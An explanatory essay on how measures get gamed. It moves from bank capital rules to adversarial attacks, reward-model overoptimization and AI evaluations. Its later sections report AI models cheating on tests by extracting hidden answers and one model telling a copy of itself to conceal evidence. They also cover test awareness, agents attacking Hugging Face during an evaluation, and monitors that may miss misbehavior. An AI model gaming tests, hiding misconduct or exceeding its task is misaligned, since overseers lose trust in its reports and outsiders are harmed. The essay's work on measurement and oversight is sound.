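The obvious way to game a leverage ratio is to hold riskier assets. Suppose a bank with assets of 1,000 must hold capital of at least 3 percent of its total assets (the leverage rule) and at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If its average risk weight is 20 percent, the leverage rule requires capital of 30 and the risk-weighted rule requires 16. The bank can then replace safe assets with riskier, more profitable ones without needing more capital, until its average risk weight reaches 37.5 percent. Beyond that point the risk-weighted rule requires more than 30, so taking more risk requires more capital.

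The leverage rule limits gaming of the risk-weighted rule in the same way. If the bank's true average weight is 50 percent, it should hold capital of 40. By reporting a weight of 30 percent, it could hold only 24 under the risk-weighted rule alone. Under both rules it must hold 30, so it gains less by lying, and it gains nothing more by reporting a weight below 37.5 percent. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite a theoretical model by Jürg Blum in which a leverage requirement also makes banks more willing to report their risk truthfully, because banks with more capital have more to lose if supervisors catch and punish them.

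An article in an industry journal, Banking Perspectives' *The Future of Payments* (2018), objects that banks will tend to find a way around any rule that regulators write in advance, and that adding rules doesn't easily solve this. The example supports part of that objection, since the bank can still game each rule up to the point where the other takes over. But the second rule is still useful because it reduces how much the bank can gain.

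The Basel Committee announced plans for an international leverage ratio at the end of 2009. To measure how banks in the European Union reacted, *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) compares banks whose ratios were below the likely minimum of 3 percent with banks that already exceeded it, before and after the announcement.

The banks with leverage ratios below 3 percent took more risk. Their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, rose about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. The increase was greater for banks further from compliance, at about 1.1 points for a bank with a leverage ratio of 2.5 percent and 3.4 points for one at 1.5 percent. But these banks also raised their leverage ratios by an additional 0.44 to 1.1 points, which is a lot for a bank that starts below 3 percent.

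To compare the two effects, Acosta Smith and colleagues used 252 cases in which European banks failed, needed state support or merged in distress. They estimated how the probability of distress depends on leverage and risk, then simulated a 3 percent minimum leverage ratio. For banks that started below the minimum, the probability fell by an average of 86 percent if their risk-weighted assets rose by 2 percentage points as a share of total assets, and by 69 percent if the share rose by 6 points. It fell by 48 percent if banks took as much extra risk as the risk-weighted rule allowed, although that estimate is less certain.

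The weak point of Acosta Smith and colleagues' study is its measure of risk. They use the banks' own risk-weighted assets and assume that banks report them truthfully, but underreporting in internal models would hide the increase in risk-taking they are looking for. The measure can also show an increase where there was none. If a bank with assets of 1,000, risk-weighted assets of 400 and capital of 25 sells 200 of zero-weighted government bonds to repay debt, its leverage ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.1 percent. Its risk-weighted share also rises, from 40 to 50 percent, although it has bought no risky assets.

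Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena (2023) provide a partial check in *Leverage ratio and risk-taking*, which compares UK banks that had to meet the new leverage ratio with similar banks that didn't. The banks under the rule did not increase the risk of their assets, and they slightly reduced their borrowing. The price of insuring their debt against default also fell relative to the other banks. Investors set that price, so it is harder for a bank to manipulate than its own risk weights. The paper's theory had predicted a shift toward riskier assets, offset by the lower borrowing.

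A bank can also meet a leverage ratio on the reporting date alone. With capital of 30 and assets of 1,050, its ratio is 2.9 percent. If it lets 50 of overnight loans expire just before that date and uses the money to repay short-term debt, it reports exactly 3 percent and can resume lending the next morning. The report is accurate but not typical of the bank's leverage. Haldane and Madouros mention that from 1869, US authorities asked national banks for reports on surprise dates to prevent such window-dressing.

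Measuring on surprise dates works only if the bank can't guess them. Averaging over every day of the quarter works better against a bank that predicts well, because there is no special day to prepare for. If a company's human reviewers were counted the same way, it would gain little by adding more just for the week of an inspection.

### A floor under the models

Regulators can keep some of the detail of internal models and still use a simple rule to limit gaming. An output floor does this by setting a minimum for the result of a bank's model. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its model and once with the standardized approach, which uses weights that regulators set. The bank may use the model's figure only if that figure isn't too far below the standardized one.

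The final version of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, sets the floor at 72.5 percent. If the standardized approach gives risk-weighted assets of 700 and the bank's model gives 400, the bank has to use 507.5. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, it needs capital of 40.6 instead of 32. If it makes its model more optimistic and gets 300, it still needs 40.6.

The floor is a backstop that works even if supervisors can't tell whether a model is dishonest, overfitted or correct. That is its main attraction when the bank understands the model better than they do. Earlier floors had different levels. When Basel II began, banks that used models had to hold at least 80 percent of the capital that Basel I required, as a temporary measure, and a 2010 US law set the floor at 100 percent of the standardized requirement.

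Aikman and colleagues found that floors could also reduce honest mistakes. They simulated a bank that estimated default probabilities from the previous five years of data. After a few good years its estimates were too low, and losses sometimes exceeded the required capital. When they added a floor of half the long-run default rate to each estimate, these shortfalls disappeared for every class of loan except the riskiest, where their number and size fell by about a third. With the floor, the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardized approaches.

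A floor penalizes banks that really are safe. A bank whose assets deserve risk weights of 400 has to hold as much capital as one whose assets deserve 507.5, so it has a reason to make riskier loans. The standardized weights also allow the same kind of arbitrage as Basel I's did. Haldane and Madouros add that a floor keeps all the complexity of the models, and they would prefer to remove the models from the rules.

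Some countries use narrower floors. Aikman and colleagues report that the risk weights on mortgages had fallen to 5 percent at some European banks, and that Sweden responded with a minimum of 25 percent. Such a floor protects regulators from the worst errors in one market but not from similar errors elsewhere.

### Pressure to change the rules

A minimum ratio can be hard to game and still be too low. Basel III's minimum leverage ratio is 3 percent, which lets a bank borrow 97 percent of the money it invests. Haldane and Madouros calculated that a cutoff of about 4 percent would have given the best balance between missed failures and false alarms in the financial crisis. The minimum would have had to exceed 7 percent to guard the largest banks against failure.

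Regulators have kept adjusting the rules since then. After the Brexit referendum, the Bank of England wanted banks to feel free to use its emergency lending. It therefore stopped counting the cash they held at the central bank as part of their assets, according to *The BoE leverage ratio*, an article on the trade website Risk.net. This reduced the capital banks needed, so the Bank raised the minimum from 3 to 3.25 percent the following year. The exception was sensible, since cash at a central bank is about as safe as an asset can be. But the leverage ratio is hard to game because it treats all assets alike, and each exception gives banks a new category to exploit.

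The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025, and British regulators were then planning to apply their version from January 2027. In the United States, regulators were moving toward lower requirements for the largest banks. *Basel Endgame*, a July 2025 commentary from Money and Banking, warned against this and reported that the average leverage ratio of the largest US banks fell from 9 percent in 2016 to about 7 percent in 2023 and stayed there, while their risk-weighted ratios did not fall.

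A regulator who watched only the risk-weighted ratio would have seen no decline. A regulator who watches two ratios can see them diverge, but someone has to examine what the banks own to tell whether the divergence comes from safer assets or from gaming.

Banks can also try to change the rule instead of their ratios. GRIP's *Relaxing bank leverage rules carries real risk, BoE warns* reports that lobby groups in the United States and Britain have asked regulators to relax leverage requirements. Sam Woods, the Bank of England deputy governor responsible for supervising banks, replied that further relaxation would be very risky. If lobbying succeeds, every bank can meet the new minimum honestly, and comparing ratios with that minimum won't show that the requirement was relaxed. A regulator of human influence would face the same problem if companies used capable AI systems to argue for a weaker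 definition as well as to look for loopholes.

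## What has machine learning found when it defends a measure against an optimizer?

Machine-learning researchers can test a measure against an optimizer repeatedly, whereas bank regulators learn how well a rule works over many years and got most of their evidence about the leverage ratio from a single crisis. The researchers train a program to judge something, such as what a picture shows or which of two answers is better, and then let an optimizer search for inputs that the program judges more favorably than it should. They can often check the result against a known right answer, which regulators of human influence will rarely have.

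### Pictures that fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that it looks the same to people, but the classifier mislabels it. In a common test, each pixel's brightness may change by at most about 3 percent of its range. A classifier that labels 95 percent of ordinary pictures correctly may get none right after such changes. The 95 percent score is accurate for ordinary pictures, but nobody chose those pictures to fool the classifier.

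Success against existing attacks is weak evidence that a defense works, because those attacks were designed to beat something else. A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat the particular defense it targets. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tried adaptive attacks on nine defenses for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their good results to hiding information that standard attacks rely on, and had hardly improved the classifier's judgments. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other in part. One defense that held up trains the classifier on altered pictures until it labels them correctly. That classifier still got 47 percent right under attack.

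Designers of defenses then began to test their work with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defenses that illustrated different ideas and got around all of them with well-known tools. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The 13 defenses were not a random sample, but almost all of them had passed what their designers considered an adaptive test.

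Even the advice on spotting false defenses became less useful once people relied on it. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defense merely hides information, and cautioned that the signs might miss some cases. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, which it is not. Similarly, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) warns that generic testing of language models can create a false sense of safety where tailored testing would reveal serious weaknesses.

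A pilot study of a human-influence indicator would have the same flaw if nobody in it gained from a better score, or if the testers tried only tricks that had worked on older indicators. It would be more convincing to give outsiders the full procedure and pay them to beat it. Even if they fail, someone else may succeed, because an attacker needs only one method that works and the designer has to show that none exists.

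### What a proof can promise

Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's output. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. If the sizes of the weights add up to 50 and no pixel may change by more than 0.03, the total can't change by more than 1.5. A picture with a total of 2 will therefore still be labeled "cat" whatever an attacker does within that limit. Proofs about neural networks are much harder, but they provide the same kind of guarantee.

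The proof covers only changes within the set. If pixels may change by 0.05, the total can fall by 2.5 and the proof no longer applies. It also doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture. Even within the set, it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it doesn't help if the classifier was wrong about the original picture.

A regulator could prove similar guarantees for an index of human influence. If the index is an average of five percentages and no company can misstate any of them by more than 4 points, the index can't be wrong by more than 4 points. The output floor for banks similarly limits how much a bank can gain from its model, whatever figure the model produces.

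The difficulty is justifying the 4 points. For pictures, it makes sense to consider only small changes, because the altered picture has to look the same to a person. A company that wants a better score has no such limit. It can split one decision into ten, buy its recommendations from an outside supplier or change who counts as the decision-maker. The stated set would have to include everything a company might do to its records and its organization, even options nobody has anticipated. A proof is more useful where something outside the company limits what it can report. For example, if the tax authority also holds the company's payroll figures, a regulator may have good reason to think they are wrong by at most a few percent.

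### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their best attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures the whole ring. Human experts have since learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

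Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals. Capability is therefore not a single scale, and an advantage in one contest may not carry over to another. This gives regulators some hope, because a narrow auditing tool might expose a weakness in a company's AI system even if that system is better than the tool at almost everything else.

But the attackers had advantages that a regulator may lack. They practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how it would respond to any position. A regulator could demand a copy of a company's AI system, but the company might replace the system before she finished. A company that faces a published indicator with a fixed formula has both of the attackers' advantages. Go also has a clear winner, whereas a regulator who fools a company's AI system still has to work out what that reveals about human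 influence.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for KataGo. Each worked against the original attacker but failed against a newly trained one.

| Repair | Games lost to attackers known beforehand | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions like those in the original attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | A few percent | 90% |
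| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The percentages don't show which repair worked best, because the defending programs searched ahead to different depths. Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring trick, which a human player can easily learn to counter. After nine rounds, the defending program could reliably beat every variation it had practiced against, but it had not learned to counter the trick in general. One new attacker used a different trick, which leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

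The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that one attacker won 65 percent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, but only 27 percent when it searched 65,536. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a hybrid network that considerably lowers an existing attacker's success rate, which had been 70 percent. These results are encouraging, but Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack generally took few resources. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure Go program.

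They also had to decide what "secure" should mean, because Go has no equivalent of a small change to a picture. Under one of their definitions, a Go program is secure if attackers need a lot of computing power to find a strategy that beats it. A regulator could use a similar definition and ask what resources it would take to beat an indicator, without claiming that the indicator is unbeatable.

### Optimizing a learned score too far

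Developers of language models can't ask people to judge every answer a model produces, so they train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then optimize the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimization continues. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They could then compare the score they were optimizing with the "true" score from the large model.

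The true score rose at first and later fell. In one method, the language model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best one. The gain in the true score then closely follows a simple formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers are from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, even though the reward model's scores keep rising.

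Gao and colleagues fitted their formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what would happen with up to 60,000. They could fit it only because they had the true score, and a developer who had that would not need a reward model. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can know the breaking point in advance.

Larger reward models and more data made the score harder to over-optimize. Gao and colleagues also tried a language model five times the size and found that it did not over-optimize the score more. The true score peaked at almost the same value of d, and the gap between the two scores hardly changed. This fits the earlier point that capability alone doesn't make an indicator worse, but they tried only two sizes of language model and did not think either could deliberately manipulate its score. *CriticHack* (2026)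 cites a contrary finding by Pan and colleagues (2022) that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more effectively.

### How much optimization the evidence supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution, and developers learn about quality only by comparing pairs of answers. However good the reward model is, the true gain can't be much more than

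σ√(2 × min{K, log M})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons, and K is the amount of optimization, equal to the square of d in the previous formula. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization can't raise this limit and may exploit errors in the reward model.

The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the benefit of searching through more answers diminishes rapidly. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9. To double the limit on the gain, developers would have to increase the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a trillion.

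Aouad and colleagues' experiments fit the formula closely, although an AI model again supplied the preferences. Institutions may not follow the same curve, especially if errors have heavy tails, but the amount of trustworthy evidence probably still limits how far it is useful to optimize an indicator. A regulator who has closely investigated only a few dozen companies has little basis for rewarding thousands of companies for finding the highest possible score.

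### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers now often grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that another AI model checks one by one. A rubric is much like a set of indicators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared weaker and stronger checkers and found that the stronger ones reduced gaming considerably but did not end it. Some of the remaining trouble arose because rubrics left out important ways for an answer to be bad, which checking the listed criteria more carefully could not fix. Strong checkers using such a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original one.

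Another defense is an ensemble, which combines several reward models trained to measure the same thing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five in *Helping or Herding?*. The five models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they often gave different scores to answers that a language model had optimized, so averaging the scores could cancel some of the errors. In one summarization task, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the language model's usual output 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble raised this to 87.3 percent if its members shared the same initial training, and to 90 percent if each member's initial training was separate.

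Averaging the scores of five reward models did not correct errors that all five shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful, about 50 percent of its answers came to contain lists, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave such answers higher scores, so the average score was higher too.

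A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors cancel out the benefit of more judges. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, together they provide as much evidence as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges is 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and adding more can never raise the figure above 5.

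Judges on AI panels seem to be about this dependent on one another in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) ten were worth about 3.5, even when all ten agreed.

Those figures describe panels that nobody is trying to fool. An optimizer can look for the errors that the judges share, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) confirms that such errors remain exploitable after averaging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model to satisfy several AI evaluators. Its accuracy on math problems improved at first, but after long training accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. An optimizer can also target agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes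 a model that earned rewards when its separate attempts at a problem gave the same answer. It learned to answer "0" to every problem, even when its own working contained the correct result.

Adding more judges of the same kind therefore helps little. The three bank ratios worked better together because they measured different weaknesses. If ten indicators of human influence all depend on logs that companies keep themselves, one convincing set of false logs could make all ten wrong. A survey of employees or a record of court rulings against the company would add more information than an eleventh statistic from the logs. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly proposes that when a panel of AI fact-checking judges is likely to share a mistake, its approval should trigger a check against outside evidence.

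Two imperfect measures can also reveal gaming if the gap between them grows. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly grades a model with both the judge that trains it and a stronger judge from a different family of models. The stronger judge isn't always right, but a constant bias in either judge can't make the gap between their scores grow. A growing gap therefore suggests that the model is learning to game its training judge. Regulators of human influence could use this method without knowing the true level of influence, although it would miss any gaming that shifts both measures equally.

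### When attackers pay for their mistakes

The attackers in these experiments could fail any number of times. Each failure used some computing time, but it brought no punishment and the target stayed the same. A company that games an official indicator may have to reorganize its work, wait a year for the next score and pay a fine if inspectors catch it. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being discovered. The company then has a 95 percent chance of escaping notice if it needs five attempts to perfect a trick, but less than a 1 percent chance if it needs 500.

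This protection depends on companies having to learn from real attempts. If the regulator publishes her formula, a company can practice in private. A capable AI system might also simulate the inspectors well enough for the company to make 499 of its 500 attempts before it submits anything. Random inspections and evidence from outside the company are harder to simulate, so the company still faces more of the risk when the regulator uses them.

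Fines also do little to stop unplanned gaming, because competition can spread a misleading reporting practice that nobody went looking for. Inspectors can remove the practices they recognize, but the ones they miss will keep spreading.

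## How well do tests of today's AI systems hold up against the systems tested?

Developers and outside testers rely on test scores to judge what an AI system can do and whether it is safe to release. A score can mislead because the test is imprecise or because someone is gaming it. Better questions and larger samples reduce imprecision but do much less against an AI system or a company that adapts to whatever the testers ask.

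### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an AI agent's ability as a time horizon. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it, and the agent may finish much sooner.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and measures a task's length by the average time of those who succeed. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to task length. An agent that succeeds at 80 percent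 of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, leading models had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

The time horizon would be imprecise even if no AI system cheated. METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long, because the professionals know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which changed its estimates somewhat, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake. By May the best agents were nearly too capable for the test to measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. More and longer tasks would reduce some of these errors, since nobody is trying to preserve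 them.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release as its flagship model. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated those runs.

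| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which two are honest successes, two are honest failures and six involve cheating. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the testers discard those runs and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Testers who use the first figure assume that the model could not have succeeded honestly in any of the six runs where it cheated, and those who use the last assume that it could have in all six.

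Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have done worse on them. Discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that confidence interval is so wide.

If reviewers catch all the cheating, the honest success rate in the example must lie between 20 and 80 percent. A regulator who only needs to know whether the rate exceeds 15 percent can still use the result. Comparing models is harder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

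METR instead relied on test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly rates the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's grounds are reasonable, but OpenAI has a stake in its own scores, and evaluators can't use a trend to identify a model that departs from it.

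### When there is less cheating to see

METR can correct only for the cheating it finds. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people check the flagged runs. Undetected cheating still counts as success, so even the cautious estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

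Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 runs and reviewers find half of the cases, so they report 20. With its successor, they report only two. That could mean the successor cheated in four runs and reviewers still found half, or that it cheated in 40 and they found only one case in 20.

Anthropic's figures on its own AI agents leave the same ambiguity. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehavior.

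Testers can estimate how many cases of cheating they miss by having two reviewers search separately. If the first finds 20 cases, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second reviewer found half of the first one's cases. If the two work independently, the second probably found about half of all the cases, so the total is about 30. Together they found 25, so they missed about five.

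This only works for cheating that the reviewers can recognize. If another 20 runs contain a trick that neither reviewer would notice, the estimate is still 30. Inserting known cheats to test the reviewers has the same limitation, because people can insert only tricks they have thought of.

### Recognizing a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that a model's rate of recognizing that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment.

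How much test recognition distorts results depends on how often a model recognizes tests and how it behaves when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. Testers would see misbehavior in 7.9 percent of tests if the model recognized 20.6 percent of them, a modest underestimate, but in only 0.5 percent if it recognized 95 percent.

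But recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and cheated in it anyway. A model optimizing for a high score may behave worse in a test than in ordinary work, so both good and bad results can mislead.

Testers could check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by comparing runs in which the model recognized the test with similar runs in which it didn't. They would usually have to identify recognition from the model's written reasoning, so they would put runs in the wrong group when the model recognized the test without mentioning it. If the model also behaved better in those runs, the comparison could show little difference between the groups even when recognition has a large effect.

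A model can also mistake real work for a test. If the model in the example suspects a test in half of its real tasks, it misbehaves in 5 percent of them instead of 10 percent. Testers therefore benefit if the model can't tell tests from real work, just as surprise inspections encourage good behavior on days when no inspector comes.

### An attack during an evaluation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. They resemble the agents that Wang and Huang expect to degrade an evaluation, because they were trying to learn about the measurement.

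The evaluation was also a poor test because some of its tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks, on which any passing score would be false. Removing the impossible tasks would have made the evaluation more accurate and reduced the incentive to cheat, but it would not have changed how far the agents would go when honest work failed.

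The conclusion about motives is less certain than a count of attacks would be. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze over a thousand very long transcripts. Their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

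### Publishing the best of ten scores

Developers can game a test without help from their AI systems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking in which users put the same question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the more helpful answer. The votes determine each model's score on a scale like the one used to rate chess players.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a few favored companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries during the period it studied. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win 64 percent of comparisons under the usual chess rating formula. Experiments on the real Arena confirmed that submitting several versions helps, even if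 they are identical.

By March 2026, the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so an advantage much smaller than the simulated one could have changed their order.

A company that enters identical copies of a model in the Arena and keeps the best score can gain only through luck. Suppose it enters 10 copies, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 15 points too high on average, but this advantage would disappear if the Arena collected new votes on that copy alone. If the versions differ, the company can also choose the one that best suits the Arena's users, and that advantage would remain in a new vote. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the same qualities help people elsewhere or the model has merely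 learned the style these users reward.

All the votes may be honest, so checking them more carefully would not reveal the problem. Someone who sees only the published ranking can't tell whether a company tested one version or 20. The Arena knows, and could publish every score or at least the number of versions tested.

### Measuring who leads the research

One indicator that Kulveit and colleagues suggest is the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Anthropic now publishes a similar measure for part of its own business. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

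The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, called "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including workplace Slack messages. According to Mint, the company rated more than 90 percent of the work at level 3 or 4 and none at level 5.

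Anthropic calls the index a prototype and acknowledges that its own models did the rating. Epoch AI describes its own use of the scale as "quite subjective" and warns that a list based on how people do research today could entirely miss progress that AI systems make in other ways.

Because the headline figure counts only work that has reached level 4, it can rise much faster than the average level of automation. Suppose the true level is normally distributed across pieces of work, with a standard deviation of half a level, and raters round it to the nearest whole number. With an average of about 3.2, raters would place 26 percent of the work at level 4 or above and 91 percent at level 3 or above, close to Anthropic's figures for August. With an average of about 2.3, they would place only 1 percent at level 4. A rise of less than one level in the average could therefore have produced the whole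 increase.

The figure is also sensitive to bias in the ratings. If Claude rated too generously by a fifth of a level, the true share for August in this example would be 15 percent instead of 26. That would still be a large increase since February, so a small constant bias can't explain the trend. A bias that grew over time could explain more of it. AI agents may document their work more thoroughly than people do, for example, so the records may increasingly overstate AI's role as agents write more of them.

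All of these errors can occur without gaming, and there is no public evidence of gaming in this case. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would want the number to be higher or lower. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid automation, but it may alarm governments and anyone worried about losing control of AI.

Work can be at level 4 even if the supervisor approves everything, so the index, like a count of human signatures, can fail to show how much influence people have.

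### What an outside check would need

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's view that other developers could produce the same index with validation by a third party. To validate it properly, outsiders would need at least four things:

- A random sample of work that they choose themselves. With 400 pieces of work, they could estimate a share of 26 percent to within about 4 points, provided that they could rate each piece correctly.
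- Human raters who know neither Claude's ratings nor the date of the work. If they rated work from February and August together, a change in the standard of rating could not pass for a change in the work.
- Evidence that doesn't come from the same records. Outsiders could follow some projects in person and count how often supervisors changed an outcome.
- The right to publish what they find, including evidence that others can check.

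Asking the staff would be easier, but the answers are hard to interpret. In a METR (2026) survey, the typical respondent reported that AI tools made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Both surveys could be poor measures even if every respondent tried to answer accurately.

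From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI, but that METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Both figures could be right, because if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

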